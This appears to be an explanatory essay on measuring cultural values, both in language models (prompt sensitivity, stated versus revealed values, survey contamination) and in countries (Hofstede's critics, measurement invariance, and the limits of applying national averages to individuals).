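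Refusals left 117 usable model-question pairs. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of them (42%). Its median was 0.87 and its maximum was 5.56. Larger models were not always steadier. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a fairly low median of 0.46, but 25 of 29 alternative prompts changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable.

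Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, the largest shift of any model. That is about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study, which used nearly the same map. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

The name *σ*culture is misleading, because the quantity is the spread between models, not between countries. The ratio shows whether the answers to a question distinguish one model from another. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the signal would be close to zero and the ratio very large, even if all the answers were clearly closer to Finland's than to Jordan's. Finding out whether a model is closer to Finland or Jordan requires comparing the noise with the spread between countries. In the example above, if country averages varied by 2.5, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.6.

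Two other choices make the noise look large. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two standard deviations to get 1.5, which they describe as a deliberately cautious upper bound. If the two sources of noise are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(0.4² + 1.1²), or 1.17. The ratio also uses the noise in a single answer, while most studies average many answers. If the standard deviation across 30 prompts is 1.1 and the prompts are a fair sample of possible wordings, their average has a standard error of 1.1/√30, or 0.2.

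Averaging cannot remove a shift that all the prompts share, though. Tao and colleagues varied the description of the respondent but kept the same neutral tone, so a friendlier tone could have moved their average elsewhere on the map.

Another problem is that refusals can keep a model off the map. Nguyen and Ahmad left out Llama 3.1 8B, which refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic speakers, which refused the one on national pride. Much of the difference between countries on the map comes from questions like these, so the map can show less about models that are trained more carefully to avoid controversy.

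### Survey answers and decisions

Even if a model always gives the same answer to a survey question, that answer may be a poor guide to what the model does. Tao and colleagues warn that models' answers to values surveys may not correlate with their behaviour, as people's answers do. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found considerable differences between models' stated values and the values their choices reveal.

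Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values in language models' questionnaire answers with the values in their choices of action. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had language models write possible actions for each, with every action expressing one of ten values from Schwartz's theory, such as security or self-direction. Five American models, five Chinese models and 47 American people chose among the actions and filled in a standard questionnaire on the same ten values.

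The importance that a model gave to each value in the questionnaire correlated at only about 0.3 with how often it chose actions expressing that value. The correlation was also weak for the human participants, at about 0.4, so a questionnaire would be a poor way to predict either group's decisions. The choices were less sensitive to wording than the questionnaire answers, with scores varying across five versions of the prompt by an average of 2.5% for choices and 9.3% for the questionnaire.

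The ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of at least 0.99 between any two. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training that gives models the same values regardless of country. But the models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the human participants' average choices, so perhaps some actions were better advice than others. For example, an action written to express a love of power may be a bad way to handle a quarrel with a sister, and a sensible adviser from almost any culture would avoid it.

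Dang and colleagues tried to connect the survey to decisions by turning its questions into 600 short scenarios. In one about the importance of religion, a company considers replacing religious holidays with ones that employees choose, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each option. All three of the small models they tested leaned further towards secular and self-expression values in the scenarios than in their direct answers.

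This result depends on another doubtful conversion. Dang and colleagues rescaled each probability to the range of the original survey question, so a 90% chance of choosing the secular option became 9.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. But a person can be almost certain to support the holiday plan while holding only mildly secular views. The team also gave both formats to 65 people in Vietnam. Their direct answers significantly predicted their choices in the matching scenarios for six of the ten topics. For the other four, the scenarios may measure something different from the survey, even in people.

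### Whether models have memorised the surveys

The World Values Survey and many other questionnaires are public, so models' training data probably includes text about them. A model that recognises a test might give the answers researchers expect instead of the ones it would give to an unfamiliar question.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for signs of data contamination in 21 models. They used four psychological questionnaires, including the Schwartz values questionnaire that Huang and colleagues used, but not the World Values Survey. The models had to reproduce questions from memory, identify what each question measured, and choose answers that would produce a given score.

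The evidence that models remember the questions is mixed. The researchers compared the models' versions of the questions with the originals for similarity in meaning, and the average score was 0.31. A short definition of the trait scores 0.32, so the typical model recalled no more than the general subject. GPT-5 did much better, scoring 0.56 and filling in 79% of missing key words. The models were nearly perfect at identifying what a question measured, but that may not require memory, since it is easy to guess that a question about being reserved measures extraversion.

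More worryingly, GPT-5 missed by an average of only 0.1 points when told to aim for a particular score on a question. Random answers would miss by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale and 2.2 on a six-point one. A capable model could therefore produce almost any values profile, but Han and colleagues did not test whether models aim for particular scores without being told to.

Memorisation matters less when researchers ask a model to estimate a population's answers, because remembering the survey results is then a legitimate way to be right. But Daryani and colleagues' results suggest that models don't simply recall the published tables. The researchers asked about specific years between 1999 and 2023, when some countries' values changed considerably. For ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical estimate covered only 45% to 68% of the real change, depending on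 the model. Six other countries had reversed direction. Only four of the 24 attempts to reproduce these reversals (six countries and four models) had both a sharp turn at the right time and at least half of the real movement.

When the prompt gave no year, the models' picture of a country was also out of date. On average, Gemini's answers best matched a survey 4.5 years older than the latest one, and Claude's best matched one 7 years older. A model that had memorised the results of each wave would do better, so these models may instead have absorbed many general descriptions of each country, some of them old.

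### The direction of the bias

The lean towards self-expression has persisted across models, developers and prompts. Ten of the models Nguyen and Ahmad tested, including some from American, French and Chinese developers, answered enough questions to be placed on the map. With neutral prompts, all ten were on the self-expression side. Their positions on that axis varied widely, however, from 0.88 to 6.05. On the other axis they ranged from −1.72 (fairly traditional) to 3.96 (extremely secular).

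The lean is weaker but still present when current models estimate other people's answers. Daryani and colleagues found that three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression even when the prompt named the country. The error was 0.12 for Qwen, 0.09 for GPT-5.5 and 0.04 for Claude, on the map where the average country is 0.40 from the centre. Gemini had no such error. The models tended to overestimate acceptance of homosexuality (4.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.6 in the pooled survey data) and abortion (4.1 compared with 3.2). On the map's other axis, Qwen's estimates were too secular and those of the other three models were slightly too traditional.

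Both studies used only English prompts, as did Tao and colleagues, so some of the lean may come from the language of the question. The mixed results for Danish, Dutch and Portuguese suggest that its strength would vary by language.

A developer can therefore expect a model to assume more tolerance and less concern with security than people in Jordan report, and can check for this in its answers to Jordanian users. But they can't calculate a correction by subtracting the model's position on the map from Jordan's. For Mistral-7B, rewriting the instructions in a different tone could change the result by 2.4 units.

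## Whether the scores measure the same thing in every country

A developer who tried to close the gap between a model and Jordan would also need Jordan's position on the map, which also comes from a survey. That position could be wrong because the respondents didn't represent the country, because the questions meant something different in Arabic, or because the answers are old. Any of these would make the score a poor description of Jordan as a whole, apart from the separate problem of applying a national score to individuals.

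### McSweeney's case against Hofstede

In 2002 Brendan McSweeney, an accounting scholar, attacked Hofstede's work in the journal *Human Relations*, calling it "a triumph of faith" in his subtitle. He objected that Hofstede had judged whole nations by the staff of one company, IBM, and that some national samples were tiny. He added that IBM had not designed its questions to measure culture, and that Hofstede treated national averages as the causes of what people do. Hofstede replied the same year in *Dimensions do not exist*.

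Hofstede defended his use of a single company, IBM, by saying that he had measured *differences* between national cultures, for which any set of equivalent samples will do. If IBM staff everywhere were 10 points more individualist than their compatriots, subtracting one country's score from another's would remove the 10 points. But around 1970, a job with an American computer firm may have attracted a more unusual group in a poor country than in a rich one. If country A was truly 50 points more individualist than country B, but IBM staff were 10 points above the national average in A and 30 above it in B, the measured gap would be only 30 points.

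While teaching at a business school in Lausanne from 1971 to 1973, Hofstede gave questions from the IBM survey to 362 managers from about 30 countries who worked for other organisations. The main differences between countries reappeared. Translation could not have produced them, because all the managers answered in English, whereas IBM had used local languages. Still, the sample averaged only about a dozen managers per country, and people who attend an international business school are probably as unrepresentative as IBM staff. The scores' correlations with surveys of representative national samples are better evidence. Such surveys supplied some of the 90 or so outside correlations in his 1980 book, a count that later passed 400. A quirk of IBM's hiring is unlikely to have produced them all.

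He did not answer the point about small samples. If the original questions were about as noisy as those in the later questionnaire, the individualism scores for the ten countries he added under a looser rule would have standard errors of 6 to 9 points. The correlations do little to show that these scores are accurate, because a table of scores can correlate well with national wealth even if several of its rows are badly wrong.

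Hofstede thought it hardly mattered what IBM had wanted from its questions. He used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" on the board for new students, and he argued that dimensions don't exist either. He saw them as constructs that researchers should keep only as long as they help to explain and predict behaviour.

This standard is reasonable, but the scores do not always meet it. *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis* (McSweeney, 2010) tested a case study that Hofstede had used in several publications to show the scores' predictive power, and found no predictive power in it. One failed case study doesn't outweigh hundreds of correlations, though Hofstede had chosen this one himself. He also conceded that repeat surveys usually confirm most but not all of the dimensions, and that different surveys confirm different ones.

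Chance could explain some of that inconsistency. The four large repeats in his 2001 book covered between 15 and 32 countries each. With 15 countries, two sets of scores have to correlate at about 0.51 to be statistically significant, so if the true correlation were 0.5, about half of such studies would not find a significant correlation. One would expect this pattern if the dimensions were real but the old scores measured them only moderately well, or if one or two of the dimensions were not real.

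Hofstede and McSweeney disagreed less about causes than their tone suggests. Hofstede wrote that economic or political factors often explain more than culture does, and that a correlation with his scores might reflect a cause, an effect or a hidden third factor. The title of his book, *Culture's Consequences*, does suggest the view McSweeney attacked, that culture is the cause, but Hofstede recalled that his publisher came up with the title. Many of his readers went further than he did. In *Beyond Hofstede*, Taras and Steel (2009) describe a field that treated culture almost exclusively as a cause, and argue that economic growth led to the rise of individualism in China. If they are right, some of what an engineer corrects for as "culture" is due to income, which can differ greatly between two applicants from the same city.

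### What a Chinese questionnaire found

A questionnaire can only reveal differences that its writers thought to ask about. Hofstede came to accept this after working with Michael Harris Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong. Bond had answers to an American values questionnaire from students in nine countries. At Hofstede's suggestion, he analysed the country averages and found four dimensions that each correlated with one of Hofstede's.

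The two researchers wondered whether their results agreed because they were both Westerners using Western questions, so they tested this with the Chinese Values Survey. Three of its dimensions matched Hofstede's power distance, individualism and masculinity. It also produced a new dimension that correlated with countries' economic growth over the previous decade, whereas the older ones had correlated only with how rich countries already were.

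Hofstede himself concluded that the researchers' culture clearly affects the outcome. The episode supports him on three dimensions, since researchers from a very different background found similar ones. It also means that nobody can tell from the data whether a list of dimensions is complete, because a team in Lagos or Lima might find another one with its own questionnaire.

### Measurement invariance

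People in two countries may answer the same survey question but report different things. A set of questions has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The groups' scores must be comparable, but they can differ.

Take the statement "Employees should follow their manager's instructions without argument", which people rate from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Suppose we could see how deferential a person really is, on a scale from 0 to 10. Leaving out random error, the standard model is

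answer = *ν* + *λ* × deference.

The *intercept ν* is the answer of someone with no deference, and the *loading λ* is how much the answer rises with each point of deference. In country A, *ν* is 2 and *λ* is 0.5, so a person with a deference of 6 answers 5. The table shows how an equally deferential person in country B might answer.

| What is different in country B | *ν* | *λ* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
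| Nothing | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The translation says "orders", which sounds harsh, so everyone agrees a little less | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| People think mainly of safety rules, so deference matters less to their answer | 2 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| People think only of safety rules, so deference doesn't matter at all | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An analyst who trusted the answers would conclude in the last three cases that the person in country B was less deferential. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out three grades of invariance, each of which permits more than the one before:

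- *Configural* invariance means that the same questions go with the same value in every country. On its own it permits no comparison of scores.
- *Metric* invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how the value relates to something else, such as whether deference rises with age by the same amount in both countries.
- *Scalar* invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers compare averages with confidence.

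A national value score is an average that is useful only when compared with other countries' averages, so it needs scalar invariance. Without it, scores built from a few questions can be badly wrong. Under the individualism formula in Hofstede's later questionnaire, a translation that shifts the answers to one question by half a step on the answer scale moves a country's score by 17.5 points, and surveying more people does not reduce the error.

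Nobody can observe deference directly, so a test of invariance needs several questions about it. If people in country B score a point lower on one question but match country A on the other three, that question is suspect. Statisticians fit a model to all the countries at once, then force the loadings to be equal across countries, and then the intercepts. They accept each restriction if the model fits the data almost as well as before. They commonly allow a standard index of fit, which runs from roughly 0 to 1, to fall by up to about 0.01.

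This test cannot detect a bias that affects every question equally. If people in country B answer every question a point too low, the shift appears in the model as a real difference in deference, and the questions pass the test. Bratt (2025) therefore warns that measurement invariance does not guarantee equivalence, and adds that researchers can still make some use of data that fail the test.

### Response styles and comparison with neighbours

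People also differ in how they use a rating scale, whatever the question. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) gives the example of two countries where most people favour something equally and should answer 3 or 4 on a four-point scale, for an average of about 3.5. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and people in the other prefer the middle of the scale, the first average rises towards 4 and the second falls towards 3. The scores can then differ by up to a third of the scale's range even though the two populations agree.

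Another response style is a readiness to agree with any statement, or to call everything important. Hofstede's later formula for individualism handles this fairly well because it subtracts the average for one question from the average for another. If everyone in a country rates all the job features 0.3 of a step more important, the shift cancels out. But the formula does not correct for extreme answers. If people in one country place every answer 30% further from the midpoint than they would in a neutral style, the differences between questions also grow by 30%, and the four questions contribute 45.5 points instead of 35.

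The *reference-group effect*, by contrast, makes countries look more alike. People asked whether they are deferential have to compare themselves with someone, and most know their neighbours much better than they know foreigners. A fairly deferential woman in a very deferential country may therefore call herself average.

Suppose the average deference in the world is 5, and people allow for a share *w* of the difference between their own country and the world. A country's reported average is then

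5 + (1 − *w*) × (true average − 5).

With *w* at one half, countries with true averages of 7 and 3 have reported averages of 6 and 4, so half the gap disappears. If people compare themselves only with their neighbours, *w* is 1 and both reported averages are 5. Within each country, the more deferential people still give higher ratings, so the answers look sensible to anyone who studies one country at a time. If *w* is the same for every question, the questions can also pass the test for scalar invariance.

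Local comparisons affect some questions less than others. People can say whether they have signed a petition without comparing themselves with their neighbours, but they might make that comparison when rating how important religion is to them. An engineer who sees a 20-point gap between two countries cannot tell from the scores alone whether response styles have widened it or local comparisons have narrowed it.

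### The dispute over the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey uses national samples, so it avoids the problem of relying on one company. But political scientists have argued for a decade about whether its questions mean the same thing in every country.

In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, using all the survey's data from 1981 to 2014. They also tested Welzel's newer index of *emancipative values*, which measures how strongly people want freedom to run their own lives and equal freedom for others. According to Sokolov, they concluded that most of these measures are comparable only among a few rich Western societies. He also notes that their test of the newer index was limited to four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by just one country each, and that it used a slightly altered version of the index.

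Sokolov then tested the full index in all ten zones. It combines twelve questions, three for each of four components:

- *autonomy*, such as whether children should learn independence
- *choice*, or whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable
- *equality* between men and women
- *voice*, such as whether protecting free speech is a priority.

The index failed even the configural test. In every zone, at least one question was only weakly related to its component, unrelated to it or related in the wrong direction. Sokolov did find one component, choice, comparable across all the countries surveyed, using a method that tolerates small differences in loadings and intercepts. This matters for the interview example because The Culture Factor's newer individualism scores for 47 countries come from questions on the same three topics as choice. Engineers can therefore compare those countries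 with some confidence on how tolerant people are of abortion and divorce. The invariance test doesn't show whether that tolerance is related to how people describe their work to an interviewer.

#### The defence

Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that the critics were applying the wrong standard. Invariance tests assume that a hidden trait causes people's answers, so the answers should rise and fall together. But an index can also be *formative*, meaning that its components define it. For example, an index of living standards might average income and schooling, and nobody would call it invalid because the two are only loosely related in some country. Welzel and Inglehart also said they wanted to describe societies rather than personalities, and that averaging over many people removes the random error in individual answers.

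Their main argument was that their value measures have predictive power. As Sokolov quotes them, the measures explain between 60% and 80% of the variation in dozens of indicators of development and institutions across about 100 countries. In a response that Rudnev posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complained that scholars who insist on internal coherence often discard measures with strong and meaningful links to the outside world.

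In 2021, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues went further in *Non-Invariance?*, arguing that failed tests are often a product of arithmetic, because survey scales have a minimum and a maximum. As a simplified example, suppose people's underlying attitudes to divorce and abortion correlate at 0.6 in two countries, and the survey asks only whether each is acceptable. In the first country, half the people say yes to each question, and the answers correlate at 0.41. In the second, 95% say yes to each. With so few people saying no, the answers correlate at only 0.27, although the underlying attitudes are just as closely related and everyone has understood the questions in the same way. A test that treats the answers as continuous numbers could therefore show a cultural difference in meaning where there is none.

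#### The answer to it

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject both the arithmetic and the alternative. Statistical methods designed for answers in ordered categories estimate the relation between the underlying attitudes rather than between the raw answers. In the simplified case, such a method would find a correlation of about 0.6 in both countries. Sokolov had already used a method of this kind for the nine index questions that have only a few possible answers, and the index still failed. The ends of the scale therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though they may well account for some failures in older studies.

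Meuleman and colleagues also consider the appeal to predictive power circular, because showing that national averages predict democracy means comparing those averages across countries, which already assumes that they are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree that researchers can apply invariance tests too narrowly, but note in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* that bias can affect the expected correlations themselves.

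Sokolov explains that averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone in a country shares, such as a bad translation or a common response style. If the same error affects several questions, it makes their national averages rise and fall together. In his simulation, shared errors could easily make the correlation between two questions twice as high among countries as among individuals. When he corrected real scores on the choice component for measurement error, their correlation with people's willingness to fight for their country weakened only from −0.50 to −0.44. But choice is the most consistent component of the index, and the others are too inconsistent to correct in the same way.

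A formative index can also give the same score to populations with different values. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, questions what a middling score of 0.5 on emancipative values means, since it could come from a population that tolerates homosexuality but wants obedient children, from one with the opposite views, or from one that is moderate about both. An engineer who adjusted a system to that score would treat all three populations alike.

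*Against the Mainstream* (2023), the rejoinder by Welzel and his co-authors, repeats that unequal averages on closed scales make the standard tests inconclusive, and that failing them doesn't make the index predict less well. It makes a good case that a failed test doesn't prove that people misunderstood the questions. But the critics have the stronger argument about comparing averages, because an index that predicts well across a hundred countries can still be far off for any one of them. If an index explains 70% of the variation in some outcome, the typical country is still about half a standard deviation from the value the index predicts. That error is tolerable for a political scientist looking for a general trend, but the interview bonus depends on the scores of two particular countries, so the errors don't average out.

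The problem is less severe between similar countries. Leitgöb and colleagues describe newer methods that search for groups of countries in which the questions work the same way. Comparing Denmark with Sweden may be sound even if comparing Denmark with Uganda is not. But a system trained in one part of the world and used in another needs comparisons like the one between Denmark and Uganda.

### Age and replication

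Hofstede's table is more than 50 years old. He believed the dimensions had roots going back centuries and, according to Taras and Steel, predicted that national cultures would not change substantially "until at least 2100". He also said he had kept only questions whose results were stable between his two survey rounds. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it selects for stability, so we can't conclude from the results that values in general are stable. Hofstede acknowledged a worldwide shift on some questions between the rounds, which were about six years apart.

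Taras and Steel had earlier combined the results of many studies over 35 years and found a persistent worldwide movement towards lower power distance and higher individualism. The change was largest in countries that had been through economic or political upheaval, such as China and the former Soviet republics. Because countries changed by different amounts, the old differences between them no longer hold, contrary to what Hofstede expected. Suppose country A scored 90 in 1970 and has risen by 5 points, while country B scored 20 and has risen by 30. The published gap is 70 points but the true gap is 45, so a bonus based on the published scores would be more than 50% too large.

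Minkov, Hofstede's co-author, carried out the most thorough check of the dimensions themselves. He used existing data and a new survey of nearly 53,000 people chosen to represent the general populations of 56 countries, and published a revised model in 2018.

| Hofstede's dimension | What Minkov found |
|---|---|
| Individualism | A robust dimension, but with a new index to replace the old scores |
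| Power distance | Apparently a facet of individualism versus collectivism, not a dimension of its own |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Its questions did not hang together, and it did not predict such things as how much people value job security |
| Masculinity | Countries that valued its "masculine" goals also tended to value the "feminine" ones |
| Long-term orientation | More coherent and useful after a radical redefinition |

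This criticism comes from a co-author, so it is hard to dismiss as hostility. It also contradicts Hofstede's 2002 statement that recent repeat studies showed no loss of validity. Yet The Culture Factor still uses the old scores for the three dimensions that fared worst.

Minkov's replacement for long-term orientation contrasts *flexibility*, which includes humility and a readiness to adapt, with *monumentalism*, which includes pride and a fixed sense of self. This dimension is closer to modesty than anything in the definition of individualism, and East Asian countries are at the flexible end. An engineer who used it for the interview scorer would give a Japanese applicant a bonus, whereas one who used the masculinity scores would take points away from her.

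## What a country's average says about a person

Even if an engineer chose the right dimension and measured it perfectly, they would still have only an average for each country. The interview scorer judges one applicant at a time, so the usefulness of that average depends on how much people within a country differ.

### The between-country share

The between-country share is the fraction of all variation in a value that lies between countries and not among people within them. Think of a person's individualism score as their country's average plus a personal deviation from it. If *σ*b² is the variance of the country averages and *σ*w² is the variance of the personal deviations, the share is

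*ρ* = *σ*b² / (*σ*b² + *σ*w²).

Suppose country averages on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 5, and individual scores within each country have a standard deviation of 15. Differences between countries then account for 25/(25 + 225), or 10%, of the total variance in individual scores.

Now take one country that is one between-country standard deviation above the overall mean of 50, and another that is the same distance below it. Their averages are 55 and 45. Pick one person at random from each. The gap between the two people averages 10 points, but it has a standard deviation of √(15² + 15²), or 21.2. If scores follow a normal distribution, the person from the less individualist country is the more individualist of the two with probability Φ(−10/21.2), or 32%, where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For any share *ρ*, the probability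 is

Φ(−√(2*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*))).

Another way to judge the share is by how much knowing a person's country improves a guess at their score. Without the country, the best guess is the overall mean, and the typical error is the standard deviation of everyone's scores. Knowing the country multiplies that error by √(1 − *ρ*).

| Between-country share | Chance that the person from the lower-scoring country scores higher | Reduction in the typical error from knowing the country |
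|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 32% | 5% |
| 20% | 24% | 11% |

If the countries in the example were twice as far apart, at 60 and 40, the person from the lower-scoring country would still have the higher score 17% of the time.

These numbers are consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' classifier usually identifying a person's country correctly. It used many answers at once, and small differences add up. With a share of 5%, a classifier using only one scale could tell people from two such countries apart 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 25 unrelated scales, each with the same share, it would be right 87% of the time. Predicting a person's values from their country has no such advantage, because the country still gives only a weak hint about each value.

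### Estimates of the share

McSweeney, in *Fashion founded on a flaw* (2013), quotes Hofstede's own finding that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the total variance in IBM employees' answers. Gerhart and Fang reanalysed the same data in 2005. McSweeney puts their result at about 2% to 4%, while Taras, Steel and Kirkman, in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), give it as 1% to 7%. McSweeney also cites a 2002 review of English-language research on individualism, in which country explained 1.2% of the variation among people.

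Estimates from single survey questions are probably too low, because people answer them carelessly or according to their mood. If half the variance in the answers reflects a lasting attitude and the rest is noise among individuals, then a 4.2% share of variance between countries in the answers means 8.4% in the attitude. Even then, the person from the lower-scoring country would rank higher about a third of the time.

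Broader samples give similar results. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three value questionnaires, answered by 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries and by representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. It found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. The small share in Hofstede's data is therefore probably not peculiar to IBM or to his questions.

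#### Averages of samples

Taras and colleagues report that differences between countries account for a higher share of the variation, between 16% and 21% depending on the dimension. They combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one, and concluded that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. But each of their data points was the average of a whole sample, such as the students or managers in one study. The 80% therefore consists of differences between samples from the same country and leaves out the differences among the people in each sample.

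Country would normally account for a much smaller share of the variance among individuals than among sample averages. Suppose differences between countries contribute 2 units of variance, other differences between samples contribute 8, and differences among people in the same sample contribute 90. With large samples, country accounts for 2/10, or 20%, of the variance in sample averages, but only 2/100, or 2%, of the variance among people. So the estimate of 16% to 21% is compatible with Gerhart and Fang's much smaller one.

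It may also understate how much countries differ. The studies used several instruments over several decades, so some of the variation between samples from the same country may come from differences in method. Taras and colleagues also merged countries with little data into regions, which left them with 32 countries and regions. All Arab countries were one unit, for example, so any difference between Egypt and Morocco counted as variation within a single "country".

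Taras and colleagues used the same data to compare country with other ways of grouping people. Seven occupational categories accounted for about half the variance in power distance, far more than country did. Country accounted for more of the variance in masculinity, 18.5% compared with 12.8% for occupation. Age and gender accounted for little. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. Their results support this best for attitudes to authority. An applicant's occupation probably predicts those attitudes better than her country does, though neither would predict one individual's attitudes well.

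Some of the other comparisons are weaker evidence against grouping people by country than they look. Economic freedom, for instance, accounted for nearly half the variance in power distance, but it is itself a property of countries. If each country's rating never changed, sorting samples by rating would keep all the samples from one country together, so it could not explain more variance than sorting them by country. It could explain more here because ratings changed over time and the merged regions contained countries with different ratings. The result suggests that people's values depend on conditions in their country when they answer, which is more a reason to distrust old scores than to ignore countries.

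### The ecological fallacy

When differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation in people's values, a national average describes individuals imprecisely. A deeper problem is that some of Hofstede's dimensions may not be traits of individuals at all.

The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds only among group averages. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, point out that researchers use the term for several mistakes. The simplest is to assume that every member of a group matches the group's average, for example that any Japanese applicant must be modest.

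Another mistake is to assume that two things that are correlated across groups are also correlated across individuals. In 1939 the psychologist Edward Thorndike constructed an example with 12 city districts. Within each district, people's intelligence had no correlation with the number of rooms they had per person, but the correlation between the district averages was 0.90. The two correlations can even have opposite signs. McSweeney cites William Robinson's 1950 analysis of American data, in which immigrants were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12), yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.53). This can happen if immigrants settle mainly in states where most other people can read.

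Hofstede's scores invite a less familiar version of the mistake, because the questions behind a dimension can go together across countries but hardly at all across people. Brewer and Venaik give his correlations for the three questions behind power distance:

| Pair of questions | Across people | Across 53 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Employees are not afraid to disagree; the manager is autocratic or persuasive | −0.05 | −0.44 |
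| Employees are not afraid to disagree; the respondent prefers a manager who consults | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| The manager is autocratic or persuasive; the respondent prefers a manager who consults | 0.07 | −0.53 |

The three questions behind uncertainty avoidance, on rules, stress and staying with an employer, show the same contrast. The average size of the correlations is 0.08 across people and 0.49 across countries.

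The small between-country share helps to explain this. If both questions have the same share *ρ*, their correlation across everyone in the survey is

*ρ* × (correlation between country averages) + (1 − *ρ*) × (correlation within countries).

Suppose 5% of the variation in each of two measures lies between countries. If the measures have a correlation of 0.5 between country averages and none within countries, their correlation across all individuals is 0.025. A strong correlation between country averages can therefore almost disappear when individuals are compared.

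An individual's "power distance score" would add up answers that are nearly unrelated. Two people could get the same score, one because they have an autocratic boss and the other because they dislike being consulted, though neither fact would help predict the other. Brewer and Venaik quote Minkov and Hofstede's statement that the dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals". The overlap calculation above therefore makes sense only for values where a person's answers to related questions tend to go together, as they are meant to for Schwartz's values. It doesn't make sense for power distance, because the country's score is not an average of any single personal trait.

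A score that does not fit each person can still be right on average for a large group of Japanese applicants if it measures a trait such as modesty, which individuals can have in different amounts. This is not true of an index whose parts are unrelated among those applicants. Venaik and Brewer (2013), in *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models*, likewise argue that neither Hofstede's nor GLOBE's scores can describe groups of consumers within a country, and for that reason doubt that the scores are much use to marketers.

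### The case for nations

The most ambitious defence of national averages accepts that individuals vary widely but denies that this counts against national culture. Welzel (2021) summarises the argument in *Nationology*, having made it with Plamen Akaliyski, Michael Harris Bond and Michael Minkov. The four researchers argue that culture is by definition shared by a group, so differences between individuals are the wrong evidence. Averaging many people's answers, they say, cancels out personal quirks and random errors and leaves the central tendency of the society that raised them. They compare a nation to a gravitational field, in which people and subcultures orbit at different distances but stay near their own nation's centre.

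Taras and colleagues, though critics, give good reasons to expect such a pull. Schools, laws, political institutions and much of the media stop at national borders. For most of history, distance and borders also restricted contact with foreigners. Taras and colleagues add that national averages can be the right tool for questions about whole countries, such as how values relate to corruption or trade.

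The evidence comes mostly from World Values Survey data. Akaliyski and his co-authors averaged people's answers by town and by region, and found that nation accounted for most of the variation between those averages. When they plotted many kinds of groups from five large countries, the groups formed distinct national clusters. After they accounted for nation, ethnic, linguistic, religious and demographic groupings explained negligible additional variation.

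*National Culture and Africa Revisited* (van Pinxteren, 2019) describes a similar test that Minkov and Hofstede did in 2012. They took 299 regions in 28 countries across East and Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world, and used a computer to group regions with similar average values, without including each region's country in the data. If national borders meant little, regions should have grouped across them. In Africa, 58 of the 64 regions grouped with others from their own country, even though colonial powers drew many of the borders with little regard for the people living there.

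Defenders can also point out that modest differences in averages produce large differences at the extremes. With the 10% share in the earlier example, about 16% of people in the more individualist country score above 70, compared with about 5% in the other. If someone chose one person from each country, the person from the less individualist country would often score higher, but a company with a million users in each would find more than three times as many strong individualists in the more individualist country.

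#### Why both sides' figures can be right

A country can account for a tenth of the variation among people and most of the variation among regions. Suppose that, out of 100 units of variance, 10 lie between countries, 2 between regions of the same country and 88 among people in the same region. The between-country share among individuals is 10%. Now average 100 people in each region. Averaging divides the 88 units by 100, so only 0.88 remain, and country's share of the variation between regional averages is

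10 / (10 + 2 + 0.88) = 78%.

The two figures differ because the 10% describes how well a country predicts a person's values, while the 78% describes how well it predicts a region's average. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, argue that comparing societies and comparing individuals are different sciences that need different methods of validation. A society can have properties that none of its members has. McSweeney repeats the example of a hung jury, which is undecided because its members have made up their minds and disagree.

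National value scores can describe countries, but they can't be used to describe individual applicants. Averaging makes the national pattern clear by removing the personal differences that an interviewer is supposed to notice.

It also limits what the clustering tests can show. If a researcher divided a country's respondents into ten groups at random, the groups would have nearly the same averages and would cluster by nation however much individuals disagreed. *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013), which extended the test to Europe, included randomly formed national groups as well as real regions. Minkov and Hofstede's result is impressive because real regions behave so much like random groups. In the example's terms, the variation between regions of one country (2) is small compared with the variation between countries (10).

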